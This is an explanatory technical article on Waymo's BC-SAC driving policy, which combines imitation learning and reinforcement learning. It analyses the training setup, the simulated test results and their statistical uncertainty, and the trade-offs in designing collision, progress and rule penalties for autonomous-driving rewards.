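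The actor produces a mean and a variance for steering and for acceleration. The simulator draws each value from a bell curve and squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1. A single bell curve fits poorly when two different actions are reasonable. If some recorded drivers waited behind the van and others pulled out around it, the curve tends to settle between the two actions or spread over both. Bronstein, Palatucci and colleagues used a mixture of eight bell curves for this reason.

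Lu and colleagues' cloning baseline can also represent both options because it assigns a separate probability to each of its 217 discrete actions. It therefore differs from BC-SAC in action format as well as in the penalties, and the difference in format could help or hurt either policy.

### The training loop

One group of computers simulates and another trains. SAC can reuse stored driving, and *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), the paper that introduced the algorithm, found that it learned from fewer samples than two popular alternatives, DDPG and PPO. BC-SAC has two replay buffers, and its training repeats four steps:

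1. Simulation workers run the current policy in recorded scenes and save each state, action, reward and next state in the rollout buffer.
2. Demonstration workers put recorded expert driving into the same format and save it in the demonstration buffer.
3. The learner makes eight RL updates to the critic and the actor.
4. The learner makes one imitation update to the actor.

Lu and colleagues chose the settings by grid search, which tries combinations from a list of candidate values.

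| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Learning rate for the actor's RL updates | 0.0001 |
| Learning rate for the critic | 0.0001 |
| Learning rate for imitation updates | 0.00005 |
| Batch size | 64 |
| Discount factor, γ | 0.92 |
| RL updates per imitation update | 8 |
| Average number of times the learner samples each stored item | 8 |
| Collision and off-road offsets | 1 m each |

The learner alternates between the RL and imitation halves of the actor objective and never takes a step on both together, so the update schedule and learning rates also affect how much imitation counts. Using the same λ with a different schedule would give a different balance. In each cycle, the learning rates of the eight RL updates add up to 0.0008, while the single imitation update has a learning rate of 0.00005. This 16 to 1 ratio doesn't mean that the penalties have 16 times the influence, because the sizes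 of the gradients matter too.

Training also depends on which scenes the workers load. Lu and colleagues picked difficult scenes using a model from *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022). The model learned from 5,600 simulated drives that ended in a collision or near miss and 80,000 that didn't. It scores a recording without simulating it again.

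Selecting hard scenes has drawbacks. When Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues trained an MGAIL-based policy on the hardest tenth of their data, it collided in 1.23% of ordinary test segments, compared with 1.50% after training on a random tenth. But its route progress fell from about 81% to 78% of the expert's, and it performed no better on easy scenes, and sometimes worse. They also note that the "expert" in fleet data can be a combination of human drivers and well-tested driving software. Lu and colleagues describe their data as human driving, but they drew it from the same source, so the cloning term may partly train the policy to imitate an earlier automated driver.

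### How far ahead the penalties reach

With γ = 0.92, a constant penalty applied at every step forever adds up to the same total as 1/(1 − 0.92) = 12.5 undiscounted steps. People often call this the horizon, although later penalties still count a little. Lu and colleagues say their recordings have 15 samples per second, but they don't give the length of a simulator step. If the simulator runs at the same rate, the horizon is about 0.8 seconds. If it uses only every third frame, the horizon is 2.5 seconds.

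A car traveling at 30 mph covers about 11 meters in 0.8 seconds, but needs about 22 meters and 3.4 seconds to stop with firm braking of 4 m/s². At 15 steps per second, a penalty 3.4 seconds away has only about 1.5% of its full weight. The critic would therefore score braking at the right moment only slightly higher than braking too late, and the policy would have to learn early braking mainly from the recordings. The policy could still learn from the penalties to leave more room or to swerve.

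Most of the simulated cases on the project page fit this, with BC-SAC leaving more clearance than MGAIL. But in two cases, BC-SAC avoids a collision by changing lanes early. This could happen because the simulator step is longer than a fifteenth of a second, or because a small difference in value led the policy to choose between two maneuvers that human drivers both use. A few selected cases aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

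### Which settings mattered

Lu and colleagues varied the reward and the weights on a tenth of their hard training set, about 40,000 segments. They first compared the distance-based penalties with a binary reward of −1 for a safety event and 0 otherwise, and the distance-based version led to fewer events. It gives the critic a signal before contact, whereas the binary reward is still 0 when the gap is 5 cm. But it also penalizes close passes and subtracts up to 2 for leaving the road, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the gradual signal, the wider margin or the larger penalty.

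Small offsets also improved performance. The collision penalty needs an offset because the distance *d* can't be negative. With an offset of zero, min(d, 0) is always zero and the penalty disappears. Raising the offset from 1 to 2 would start the penalty a meter earlier and double its size at contact. The off-road penalty still works with an offset of zero because *e* changes sign at the road's edge, so the penalty starts when the car leaves the road. The same change in offset can therefore affect the two penalties differently.

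Lu and colleagues varied the weights on the collision and off-road penalties, keeping their sum at 2, and found that a balanced split worked best. Balancing the weights on imitation and RL also worked best. Since they judged the weights by failure rate, this suggests that copying humans helps the policy avoid crashes, as well as making its driving look natural. They had to find the balance by trial and error, which they list as a limitation.

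Results from related methods also support keeping an imitation signal. When Bronstein, Palatucci and colleagues added cloning to MGAIL, the share of segments with collisions on recorded routes fell from 1.20% to 0.77%. *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving in Photorealistic Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) trained a camera-based policy by offline RL, with a penalty of −10 for safety events and a small reward for driving like an expert. Removing the expert reward reduced route completion from 46.5% to 26.5%.

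BC-SAC's standard reward has no term for progress. When Lu and colleagues added a small one, the policy traveled significantly farther along its route without a major increase in safety events. Large progress rewards worsened its performance.

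## What Waymo's tests of BC-SAC found

In simulation, Lu and colleagues compared BC-SAC with plain behavior cloning (BC), MGAIL, and SAC trained only on the collision and off-road penalties. BC-SAC failed least often in the hardest scenes. Its advantage over BC was large and fairly certain, but the one over MGAIL was smaller and could be partly due to chance. In ordinary driving, MGAIL failed less often than BC-SAC and covered more of the route.

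### The test scenes

The scenes were ten-second segments from over 100,000 miles of driving by Waymo's fleet in San Francisco. (Lu and colleagues write over 100,000 hours in one place, but their 6.4 million training segments total only about 17,800 hours.) All recordings from one vehicle on one day went into the same set, either training or test, so that test scenes wouldn't be near-copies of training scenes.

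In each test, the policy drove one car through a recorded segment in log replay. The segment counted as a failure if the car's outline overlapped another object or left the drivable surface at any time step, so a scrape counted the same as a high-speed crash. The other measure was route progress, the distance the car traveled along its route as a percentage of the distance the human driver covered.

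Lu and colleagues trained each method separately on all the training segments, on the hardest 10% and on the hardest 1%, with three random seeds each time. They then tested the policies on 10,000 unselected driving segments and on three harder sets: 66,000 from the hardest half, 19,000 from the hardest 10% and 1,200 from the hardest 1%. The 10,000 unselected segments are too few to include all the hard ones, so at least some of the hard segments must come from a separate pool of recordings.

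### How Waymo ranked scenes by difficulty

Waymo's engineers regularly run new versions of their driving software on recorded scenes, and human labelers check the simulations for collisions and near misses. Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues trained the difficulty classifier on the results, counting only events attributable to the software, not to other road users.

The classifier uses two top-down pictures of each recording, one showing the Waymo car's path and the other showing the road and the movements of everyone else. A network trained to decide whether two pictures belong to the same recording converts each picture into a list of numbers. A smaller network then uses these numbers to predict whether a simulation of the scene would end in a collision or near miss.

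The classifier's scores are useful for ranking scenes, but a score of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance of trouble, because Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues discarded most of the uneventful simulations before training. In their training data, the hardest tenth of segments had an average score of 0.573 and the easiest tenth 0.013. The Waymo car was the only moving road user in about half of a random sample of segments, so selecting hard scenes removes many segments in which nothing else is moving.

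A high score means a scene was difficult for the driving software Waymo was developing at the time. A different policy, based on MGAIL, also collided more often in scenes with higher scores. However, other scenes may be difficult for a policy trained with penalties. The classifier also doesn't account for how serious a collision would be.

### Failures in the hardest scenes

The table gives the results for policies trained on the hardest 10% of the data. Each figure is an average over three seeds, with the standard deviation between seeds after the ± sign.

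| Method | Failures, hardest 1% (%) | Failures, hardest 10% (%) | Failures, hardest 50% (%) | Failures, unselected driving (%) | Route progress, unselected driving (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 5.79 ± 0.82 | 3.45 ± 0.72 | 2.71 ± 0.57 | 3.64 ± 0.31 | 98.06 ± 0.18 |
| MGAIL | 4.21 ± 0.95 | 2.57 ± 0.52 | 2.20 ± 0.52 | 2.45 ± 0.35 | 96.57 ± 1.19 |
| SAC | 4.33 ± 0.47 | 4.11 ± 0.63 | 3.66 ± 0.47 | 5.60 ± 0.86 | 71.05 ± 2.47 |
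| BC-SAC | 2.59 ± 0.31 | 2.01 ± 0.29 | 1.76 ± 0.20 | 2.81 ± 0.26 | 87.63 ± 0.58 |

On the project page, Lu and colleagues report that BC-SAC reduces failures on the most difficult scenes by over 38% compared with imitation alone. That figure is the reduction relative to MGAIL, the stronger of the two imitation methods (1 − 2.59/4.21 = 38%). BC-SAC had 55% fewer failures than plain cloning and 40% fewer than SAC.

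The size of the gain depends on the training data. The next table gives failure rates on the hardest 1% of scenes for all three training sets.

| Training data | BC (%) | MGAIL (%) | SAC (%) | BC-SAC (%) | BC-SAC's reduction from BC | BC-SAC's reduction from MGAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All segments | 9.74 | 7.28 | 5.29 | 3.72 | 62% | 49% |
| Hardest 10% | 5.79 | 4.21 | 4.33 | 2.59 | 55% | 38% |
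| Hardest 1% | 7.66 | 4.24 | 4.15 | 3.61 | 53% | 15% |

Training on harder scenes helped the imitation policies about as much as adding penalties did. Using only the hardest 10% of the data reduced cloning's failures by 41% and MGAIL's by 42%, which brought MGAIL close to a BC-SAC policy trained on all the data. The penalties helped most when hard scenes were a small share of the training data, as one would expect if penalties compensate for missing examples. But the 15% in the last row is uncertain, because the gap between BC-SAC and MGAIL there is smaller than the variation between seeds.

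Every method did best after training on the hardest 10%, except that SAC failed slightly less often on all three hard test sets after training on the hardest 1%. These differences are also within the variation between seeds.

All of these failure rates are far too high for driving on real streets. BC-SAC's 2.59% rate in the hardest scenes amounts to about one failure every six and a half minutes of simulated driving. Bronstein, Palatucci and colleagues provide a rough comparison with the recorded drivers. They replayed the recorded cars' own paths through 82,198 unselected segments and counted a collision in 0.05% and an off-road event in 0.26%. Replay gives the recorded drivers an advantage because the traffic moves exactly as it did around them, but BC-SAC's 2.81% failure rate on unselected driving is still about nine times the sum of their two rates. Lu and colleagues note that an engineer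 could add a separate, non-learned safety layer to the policy, but they did not test one.

### How certain the gains are

The hardest test set has only about 1,200 segments, so the percentages represent small numbers of failures: roughly 31 for BC-SAC, 51 for MGAIL, 52 for SAC and 69 for BC. If failures in different segments are independent, the 95% interval is 20 to 42 failures for BC-SAC and 37 to 64 for MGAIL, and the interval for the difference between them is about 2 to 37. BC-SAC's true reduction in failures could be anywhere from about 5% to 60% relative to MGAIL, and from about 32% to 70% relative to BC.

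The methods all drove the same scenes, but this calculation assumes that each drove a separate sample. Comparing them segment by segment would probably give a narrower range. Averaging over three seeds reduces some of the noise, but it doesn't add scenes.

Variation between training runs adds uncertainty too. MGAIL's failure rate on the hardest 1% had a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points between seeds, more than half of its 1.62-point gap to BC-SAC. Based on variation between seeds, that gap is about 2.8 standard errors, which is borderline with only three runs per method. BC-SAC's gap to cloning is about 6 standard errors.

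The larger test sets help with the shortage of scenes, but they suggest a smaller gain. On the 19,000 segments from the hardest 10%, BC-SAC failed 22% less often than MGAIL. It had a lower average failure rate in all nine combinations of training set and hard test set, though these results overlap too much to count as nine separate confirmations. BC-SAC probably fails less often than MGAIL in hard scenes, but 38% is a rough estimate of how much less.

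### Ordinary driving

On unselected driving, MGAIL failed in 2.45% of segments and BC-SAC in 2.81%. Given the variation between seeds, this difference could be due to chance. The evidence that MGAIL fails less often is stronger for policies trained on all the data. Of these, MGAIL failed in 2.48% of segments and BC-SAC in 3.35%, which is about a quarter fewer failures for MGAIL and a gap of about 3.5 standard errors.

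BC-SAC also failed slightly more often in unselected driving than in the hardest 1% of scenes, though the difficulty ranking should produce the opposite. SAC had the same pattern. If half the unselected scenes were hard and half were easy, and BC-SAC failed in 1.76% of the hard ones, it would have to fail in 3.86% of the easy ones to reach its overall failure rate of 2.81%.

When trained on all the data, SAC and BC-SAC failed more often in unselected driving than in the hardest half of scenes, while BC and MGAIL failed less often. The penalties therefore seem to have caused some of the failures in easy scenes. The unselected scenes come from different recordings, which may be part of the explanation, but BC and MGAIL drove the same test sets. Training on hard scenes can also make a policy worse at easy ones, but these policies had trained on everything.

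Slow driving is one possible cause. SAC and BC-SAC covered less distance than the human drivers, and replayed traffic can run into a slow car from behind. Separate collision and off-road rates for easy scenes would help test this explanation.

BC-SAC's route progress was 87.6% after training on the hardest 10%, compared with 98.1% for BC and 96.6% for MGAIL. It may have driven about 12% slower everywhere, or stopped completely in about one scene in eight and kept pace in the rest. Passengers would notice the stops much more. The standard reward has no progress term, which probably contributed to the lower progress.

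Progress also varied between seeds. BC-SAC trained on all the data averaged 95.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.6 points. Two policies that drove as far as the human drivers and one that drove only 85% as far would give almost exactly these figures. When trained on the hardest 1%, BC-SAC averaged 75.0%, with a standard deviation of 17.2 points.

A policy that covers less distance has fewer chances to fail. Dividing the failure rates on unselected driving by route progress gives 3.2% for BC-SAC and 2.5% for MGAIL, which widens MGAIL's lead. Lu and colleagues report progress only for unselected driving. If progress were the same in the hardest scenes, this adjustment would reduce BC-SAC's gain over MGAIL there from 38% to about 32%, so BC-SAC's shorter distance could explain some of the gain, but probably not most of it. The adjustment is crude because driving slowly also changes the risk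 per mile.

### How BC-SAC might fail

The failure rate counts collisions and off-road events together, regardless of who caused a collision. Lu and colleagues illustrate individual simulated drives, but they chose cases in which BC-SAC succeeded and another method failed, so these examples don't show how BC-SAC itself fails. In one, MGAIL leaves too little room for an oncoming vehicle and collides with it.

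The penalties, as designed, may not discourage driving in the wrong lane. A car in the wrong lane with plenty of space around it gets no penalty, and the reward can even favor that lane if moving into it increases the distance to a nearby vehicle. The failure rate would count this error only if the car also hit something or left the road. Bronstein, Palatucci and colleagues also counted leaving the planned route as a failure, so their test would detect a car that missed its turn.

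Another road user could also hit BC-SAC's car after it leaves the recorded path. The collision may or may not be the policy's fault. If BC-SAC moves into a gap that a real driver would have left open, log replay caused the collision. If it cuts in front of a car that has no time to brake, the collision would happen on a real street too. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't account for how other road users might react to the car's unusual actions.

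A policy trained with a penalty can still stay close to the human path. When Grislain and colleagues added their simple penalty to cloning in Waymax, the policy with the full recorded scene stayed slightly closer to the recording, and its average divergence fell from 3.79 to 3.67. A policy that avoids an early error can stay near the human path for longer, even if the penalty sometimes makes it leave more space than the human did.

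### What the comparisons can't separate

The ideal test of the penalties would compare two policies that differ only in whether they were trained with penalties, but BC-SAC differs from both imitation methods in several other ways.

| Method compared with BC-SAC | Trains in closed loop | Receives the penalties | Other differences from BC-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | No | No | Chooses from 217 discrete actions; batch size of 256 instead of 64 |
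| MGAIL | Yes | No | Learns from a discriminator and from gradients passed through the simulator; uses a mixture of bell curves for its actions |
| SAC | Yes | Yes | No cloning updates |

The 55% gain over cloning reflects both the penalties and closed-loop training. MGAIL, which also trains in closed loop but without penalties, had a 27% lower failure rate than cloning on the hardest 1%. Closed-loop imitation may therefore account for a large part of the gain, although MGAIL also differs from cloning in its algorithm and network.

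MGAIL is a better comparison for the penalties because, like BC-SAC, it trains in closed loop. But the learning algorithms differ: BC-SAC trains a critic to estimate future penalties, while MGAIL directly calculates how a change in an early action would affect the discriminator's later outputs. Adding the same penalties to MGAIL would show their effect more clearly. Bronstein, Palatucci and colleagues mention reward shaping and reinforcement learning as possible ways to improve MGAIL, but leave both for later work.

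The MGAIL baseline may also have been weaker than it could have been. In Bronstein, Palatucci and colleagues' test, MGAIL with route information failed in at most 1.97% of segments, less than half as often as cloning, which failed in at least 4.60%. Their best version, which added a cloning loss to MGAIL, failed in at most 1.14%. In Lu and colleagues' test on unselected driving, MGAIL trained on all the data failed 57% as often as cloning. These ratios are only roughly comparable because the test scenes and cloning baselines differ. Lu and colleagues say they used the earlier study's network design and settings, but they don't specify whether their baseline included the cloning loss.

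The comparison with SAC is the cleanest of the three because Lu and colleagues gave SAC the same network and settings as BC-SAC and left out only the cloning updates. Adding cloning to RL reduced failures by 40% in the hardest scenes and by half in unselected driving, and raised route progress from 71% to 88%. It also made the driving more like a human's. SAC often used extreme steering and acceleration, which produced swerves and abrupt changes of speed. The distribution of BC-SAC's actions was close to that in the recordings. A similar distribution doesn't show that BC-SAC chose each action at the right moment, because a policy could brake as often as people do but in the wrong places.

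The study therefore provides clearer evidence that cloning improves RL than that penalties improve imitation. But the SAC result also depends on the reward, which Lu and colleagues kept simple because they expected imitation to teach the policy everything else. SAC had to learn from that same incomplete reward without any human data. In *V-Max*, Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues (2025) varied the reward, network, inputs and training data for RL in an extended version of Waymax, and produced a policy that completed 97.4% of the scenarios in Waymo's public driving dataset. Those scenarios and rules differ from Lu and colleagues', so the figure can't be compared directly with SAC's failure rates, but it suggests that RL with a fuller setup can do much better without cloning than SAC did.

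Grislain and colleagues came closer to isolating what penalties add to cloning, because their two policies used nearly the same network and differed mainly in the RL loss. With the full recorded scene, the policy trained with the RL loss had about 5% fewer scenarios with a collision and 14% fewer with the car off the road. These gains were much smaller than the 55% reduction in failures that Lu and colleagues found in their hardest scenes. Several differences could explain the gap. Grislain and colleagues gave the RL loss a low weight, their penalty began only at contact, they used a different RL algorithm, and their cloned policy was much weaker.

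## Choosing what the penalty punishes

BC-SAC's reward covers only closeness to other vehicles and to the road edge. The failures that remained after training partly reflect that choice. Lu and colleagues sorted the failures in 80 sampled hard scenes by type, and their counts total 40 for each policy.

| Type of failure | MGAIL | BC-SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Clips something with its side while moving | 16 | 8 |
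| Leaves the road | 8 | 2 |
| Drives into another vehicle | 8 | 7 |
| Runs a red light and collides | 2 | 1 |
| Enters another lane wrongly and collides | 0 | 7 |
| Another road user hits it after it departs from the recording | 6 | 15 |

Because the totals are equal, the table compares the mix of failures, not how often each policy failed. Clipping and leaving the road, which the penalties target directly, account for 24 of MGAIL's failures and 10 of BC-SAC's. The last two rows account for 6 of MGAIL's and 22 of BC-SAC's. The sample is small, but a designer should expect training to reduce the penalized errors and leave other errors as a larger share of the failures.

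### Contact or closeness

A penalty for contact alone is easy to define and doesn't discourage a safe, tight pass. A closeness penalty gives the critic an earlier signal and worked better in Lu and colleagues' test, but it also punishes close passes that do no harm. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) calls it reward shaping when designers reward behavior that usually accompanies good driving instead of the outcome they want, and warns that strong optimization can increase the shaped quantity while making the driving worse. A car that loses points near every parked vehicle may wait behind one, swing into the oncoming lane or keep to the far edge of its own.

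BC-SAC's formulas have another problem in narrow gaps. Suppose the car has a total clearance of 1.2 m between the van and the road edge. In the middle, 0.6 m from each, its penalty is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. At 0.2 m from the van and 1 m from the edge, the penalty is 0.8 + 0 = 0.8, so the penalty doesn't favor centering the car. Squaring each term would fix this by making the penalty 0.32 in the middle and 0.64 close to the van.

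Designers can also use time to collision, which takes speed into account. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) trained a planner entirely by RL in the CARLA and nuPlan simulators. Its reward function projects every road user forward for one second at constant speed. If the car would overlap something in that projection, the policy earns only half its usual reward for a while. This penalizes driving fast toward a stopped car, but not creeping past a van 30 cm away. The constant-speed assumption can cause false alarms, for example when a crossing car is already braking.

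### All collisions or only at-fault ones

Penalizing every collision is simple, and it encourages the policy to allow for other people's mistakes. But in log replay, it also penalizes crashes that happen only because the recorded traffic can't react. Jaeger and colleagues show a nuPlan case in which their car hits pedestrians who keep to their recorded paths, and veers off the road while trying to avoid them.

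Penalizing only at-fault collisions requires a rule for assigning fault. The benchmark *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) follows nuPlan's approach. The policy's car is at fault if it drives into something stationary or ahead of it, but not if it was standing still or another car hit it from behind. In a side impact, it is at fault only if it was changing lanes. Contact with a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, always counts.

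Such rules can create loopholes. A policy could brake hard in front of a following car, or stop in the middle of an intersection, without being at fault under this one. Jaeger and colleagues ignore collisions in nuPlan when their car is stationary, because some of these collisions are unavoidable in replayed traffic. This also excuses a car that has stopped in a bad place.

The choice affects the test results too. Excluding cases in which another road user hit the policy's car leaves 25 failures for BC-SAC and 34 for MGAIL in Lu and colleagues' sample. If the same share of each policy's failures remained in the hardest 1% of scenes, BC-SAC's advantage over MGAIL would grow from 38% to about 55%. That estimate is probably too high, since some of the excluded crashes may have happened because BC-SAC slowed or cut in where the human driver hadn't.

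### Equal or weighted by severity

An equal penalty for every collision saves the designer from comparing harms, but it punishes a scrape as much as a high-speed crash. Knox and colleagues list two published rewards that vary the penalty. LeTS-Drive, a method for driving through crowds, gives −1000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the car's speed in meters per second. CIRL, an earlier combination of imitation and RL, subtracts 100 for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian and 50 for hitting anything else. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) uses a penalty that rises more slowly with speed, −C(1 + 0.1v), where C varies between simulated drivers.

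LeTS-Drive's formula penalizes a crash at 10 m/s 67 times as heavily as one at 1 m/s, while the gentler formula penalizes it only 1.8 times as heavily. The steep formula is closer to the physics, because crash energy grows with the square of speed. But it can also teach a policy to drive very slowly, since slowing from 10 to 1 m/s cuts the penalty for a crash by over 98% even if the crash is just as likely. Both formulas use the car's own speed, so a car that pulls out slowly in front of a fast truck gets a small penalty for a severe crash.

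### Ending the drive at a crash

Ending the simulated drive at a crash resembles real life, and it takes away any reward the policy could still have earned. BC-SAC's reward consists only of penalties, so the policy has no further reward to lose. With a progress reward, the loss depends on how much of the drive remains. CaRL's policy earns up to 1 point for each percent of the route and loses 1 point for a collision, so it loses up to 101 points by crashing at the start but only up to 3 by crashing with 2% of the route left.

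Jaeger and colleagues ran into this problem in nuPlan, where every simulation lasts 15 seconds but the car can finish its route sooner. The policy drove aggressively to make quick progress and put less emphasis on avoiding collisions. They added a survival bonus of 0.4 points per step, which the car stops earning if it crashes. Over all 150 steps, the bonus adds up to 60 of the 100 available points.

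Other designs handle the aftermath of a collision differently. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), the simulator stops the offending car where it is, leaving it as an obstacle for everyone else. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores driving in blocks of 3.2 seconds. A block with a collision, or with the car more than half a meter off the drivable area, gets a flat −5, so progress before the crash can't offset the penalty.

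### Progress, comfort and traffic rules

Designers usually add a progress reward so that the policy can't do well by staying parked, and *SceneFactory* (2026) also penalizes driving below 1 m/s. If the progress reward is too large, the policy takes risks to cover distance. Progress is also hard to define. Knox and colleagues compare a policy that always stops halfway with one that completes half its trips and never starts the others. Both make the same average progress, but the authors would much rather commute with the second.

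Rewarding the right speed can also backfire. Roach, an older RL planner for CARLA, rewards the car for matching a target speed set by hand-written rules, which is zero at a red light. When Jaeger and colleagues retrained Roach, it sometimes learned to wait at a green light for the next red one, because standing at a red light earned the full speed reward with no risk of a crash. Many training runs got past this stage, but the final policies still slowed down when approaching green lights. *CRAFT* (2026), a method for fine-tuning driving policies, distinguishes zones where the car must stop from zones where it must go, and sets a minimum speed in the zones where it must go.

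Terms for comfort and lane position have drawbacks too. Without a comfort term, a policy can brake and steer harshly without penalty, but a heavy one could discourage an emergency stop. Jaeger and colleagues found that a policy with no lane-center term ignored lanes. In nuPlan, they had to allow half a meter of deviation from the center, since a car sometimes has to move over for parked vehicles. One reward that Knox and colleagues reviewed penalizes every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver.

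If comfort and lane penalties are subtracted from progress, clumsy driving can score worse than not driving. CaRL instead multiplies progress by factors between 0 and 1, which reduce the reward for poor driving but never push it below zero.

The table below starts from the behavior and gives a likely cause.

| What the car does | Likely cause in the reward | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Stays parked or crawls | Only penalties, or a steep speed weighting | A small progress reward |
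| Waits at green lights | Reward for matching a target speed of zero | Reward distance along the route |
| Swerves off the road to avoid traffic | Penalties for unavoidable collisions | Reactive traffic or a fault rule |
| Stops in other drivers' way | No penalty for collisions while stationary | A penalty for blocking traffic |
| Hugs one edge of its lane | A closeness penalty with obstacles on one side | A smaller margin, or time to collision |
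| Takes risks near the end of a drive | Little reward left to lose | A survival bonus |
| Uses the wrong lane or runs red lights | No term for the rule | A penalty for breaking it |

### The collision rate at which driving breaks even

Many of these faults are visible in the reward before anyone trains a policy. Knox and colleagues propose eight sanity checks. Four identify definite faults:

- The reward includes shaping with no assurance that it is harmless.
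- It ranks two drives in the opposite order from nearly everyone.
- It accepts more risk than people do.
- Trained policies exploit a loophole in it.

The other four are warnings: a missing outcome, an outcome counted twice, a reward tuned by trial and error, and an incomplete published description.

Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 publications on RL for driving. Thirteen clearly used reward shaping. All eight research teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward until the policy behaved acceptably. For nine publications, Knox and colleagues could calculate the return of a car that stays parked and of one that drives well until it crashes halfway. Seven of the nine rewards gave the car that crashes a higher return than the parked car.

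To check risk, they calculate how often a policy could crash before the reward favored staying parked. Suppose a car earns 1 point per 100 m and loses 100 points per collision. A kilometer earns 10 points, so one collision cancels the reward from 10 km of driving. The policy therefore scores better by driving than by staying parked only if it crashes less than once per 10 km on average.

Knox and colleagues' general method finds the probability p of a successful trip at which

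G(parked) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash),

where G is the undiscounted return. For 1 km trips in this example, the three returns are 0, 10 and 5 − 100 = −95, so p = 95/105, or about 0.905. The distance per collision is then (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × 1 km = (9.5 + 0.5) × 1 km = 10 km. To break even at one collision per million kilometers, the penalty would have to be 10 million.

Knox and colleagues roughly estimated how often drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the US crash. Under even the strictest of the nine published rewards, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often would still score better by driving than by not driving.

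One objection is that a realistic penalty would stop an untrained policy from learning to drive. The policy crashes constantly, so it would earn more reward by not driving. Knox and colleagues answer that designers could start from a better policy or raise the penalty gradually. The objection is weaker for hybrids, because imitation learning can provide a policy that already drives.

CaRL's reward also scores a crash higher than staying parked. A car that never moves scores 0, and one that crashes halfway through its route scores 50 − 1 = 49. Jaeger and colleagues kept the penalty small so that the policy wouldn't lose points for starting to drive early in training. Their policy still had about 85% fewer vehicle collisions than Roach. A reward that fails the test can therefore still produce a comparatively careful driver, if training finds a policy that completes most routes without crashing.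 The test is more informative when some risk is unavoidable and the policy has to decide whether to go.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that some of the checks are impractical to do by hand because nobody can list every situation in complex traffic where a reward might encourage bad behavior. It suggests generating critical scenarios automatically as a first step toward testing rewards.

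### Why a hybrid hides the break-even rate

The calculation gives no usable figure for BC-SAC because its standard reward has no progress term. A car parked with enough space around it scores 0 if other traffic reacts to it, and any drive with some risk of a collision scores less on average, so no collision rate is low enough for the reward alone to justify driving. Jaeger and colleagues point this out and say BC-SAC drives anyway because of the cloning term and because replayed traffic runs into a stationary car.

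The cloning term puts a price on stopping where the human drove on. Suppose that the policy can only go or stop, x is the probability that it goes, and the critic rates stopping Δ points higher because going risks a collision. If the state is equally common in both averages of the BC-SAC objective, training maximizes

−xΔ + H(x) + λ log x,

where H is the entropy and λ the imitation weight. The best x satisfies Δ = log((1 − x)/x) + λ/x. The policy goes half the time when Δ = 2λ.

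If the discounted collision penalty is 5 points, the policy reaches that even split when going has a collision probability of 2λ/5. That is 40% for λ = 1, 4% for λ = 0.1 and 0.4% for λ = 0.01. The imitation weight therefore plays the same role as the progress reward in the earlier example. Doubling that weight or halving the collision penalty doubles the threshold.

λ alone doesn't determine the distance driven per collision, which also depends on how often such choices arise and on BC-SAC's update schedule. Designers therefore have to train policies with several values of λ and count the collisions. They should repeat the count if they replace log replay with reactive traffic, since the policy then has less incentive to keep moving.

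### A few terms or many

The case for few reward terms is that imitation supplies the rest, while each extra term can conflict with the others. CaRL provides some evidence for simplicity, although it uses no human data. Jaeger and colleagues compared CaRL's reward with Roach's, which adds up several terms. They measured performance by CARLA's driving score, which is route completion reduced for each infraction. With 256 examples per training update, the policy scored 34 with Roach's reward and 21 with CaRL's. With 1,024, the score with Roach's reward fell to 2, because the policy got stuck not driving on many routes, while the score with CaRL's rose to 38. With far more training, CaRL reached 64, compared with 62 for an imitation planner and 73 for a rule-based planner that had extra information about the test scenarios.

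But CaRL's reward is simple in structure, not in detail. Only route completion earns points, while six kinds of event end the drive and five factors can reduce those points. Jaeger and colleagues also trained a version for nuPlan that summed separate terms for progress, time to collision, speed and comfort, as the benchmark's own score does. It scored about 2.5 points higher there than the route completion version. In early CARLA tests the same kind of reward did worse, because a stationary car could collect most of it. The number of terms seems to matter less than whether the policy can earn points without driving.

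The case for more terms is that imitation doesn't reliably teach traffic rules. BC-SAC's seven lane failures are one sign of this. A more recent example is *AXE*, a driving-challenge entry by Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026). They trained a camera-based planner by imitation, then refined it with RL using a reward that covers progress, lane alignment, staying near the route and safety violations. They acknowledge that the planner can run red lights, because the labels that teach it to score possible paths omit the light's state. They also warn that it may drive less smoothly than a human, since comfort isn't one of the selection criteria. They don't report how often either problem occurs.

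A reasonable division is to leave driving style to imitation and put the most important rules in the reward. Recordings show lane position and gentle braking almost constantly, and small errors in them are rarely dangerous. Running a red light or entering an oncoming lane can be fatal, and a closeness penalty may itself cause the car to cross the line. None of these studies compared a short and a long reward in the same hybrid, so this division is a judgment.

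A rule penalty also needs accurate data about the rule. Jaeger and colleagues dropped their red-light and stop-sign penalties in nuPlan because the recorded human drivers regularly crossed the marked stopping areas, partly because of labeling errors and partly because people do drive that way. In a hybrid, the cloning term would then train the policy to cross these areas while the penalty punished it for doing so.

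## Choosing how closely the policy must follow human data

Human recordings and a hand-written reward can favor different actions, for example at nuPlan's stop signs. The action the policy learns then depends on how designers combine the two signals. They have three main options.

Training can alternate between RL updates, which use the reward, and imitation updates, which use the recordings. BC-SAC, for example, makes eight RL updates for each imitation update.

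With a KL penalty, designers first train a policy by imitation and keep a frozen copy as an anchor. RL then maximizes the reward minus a penalty that grows as the policy's action probabilities move away from the anchor's. The penalty uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

The simplest option is to train the policy by imitation, then fine-tune it on the reward. The human data determines where RL starts, but fine-tuning need not keep the policy close to that starting point.

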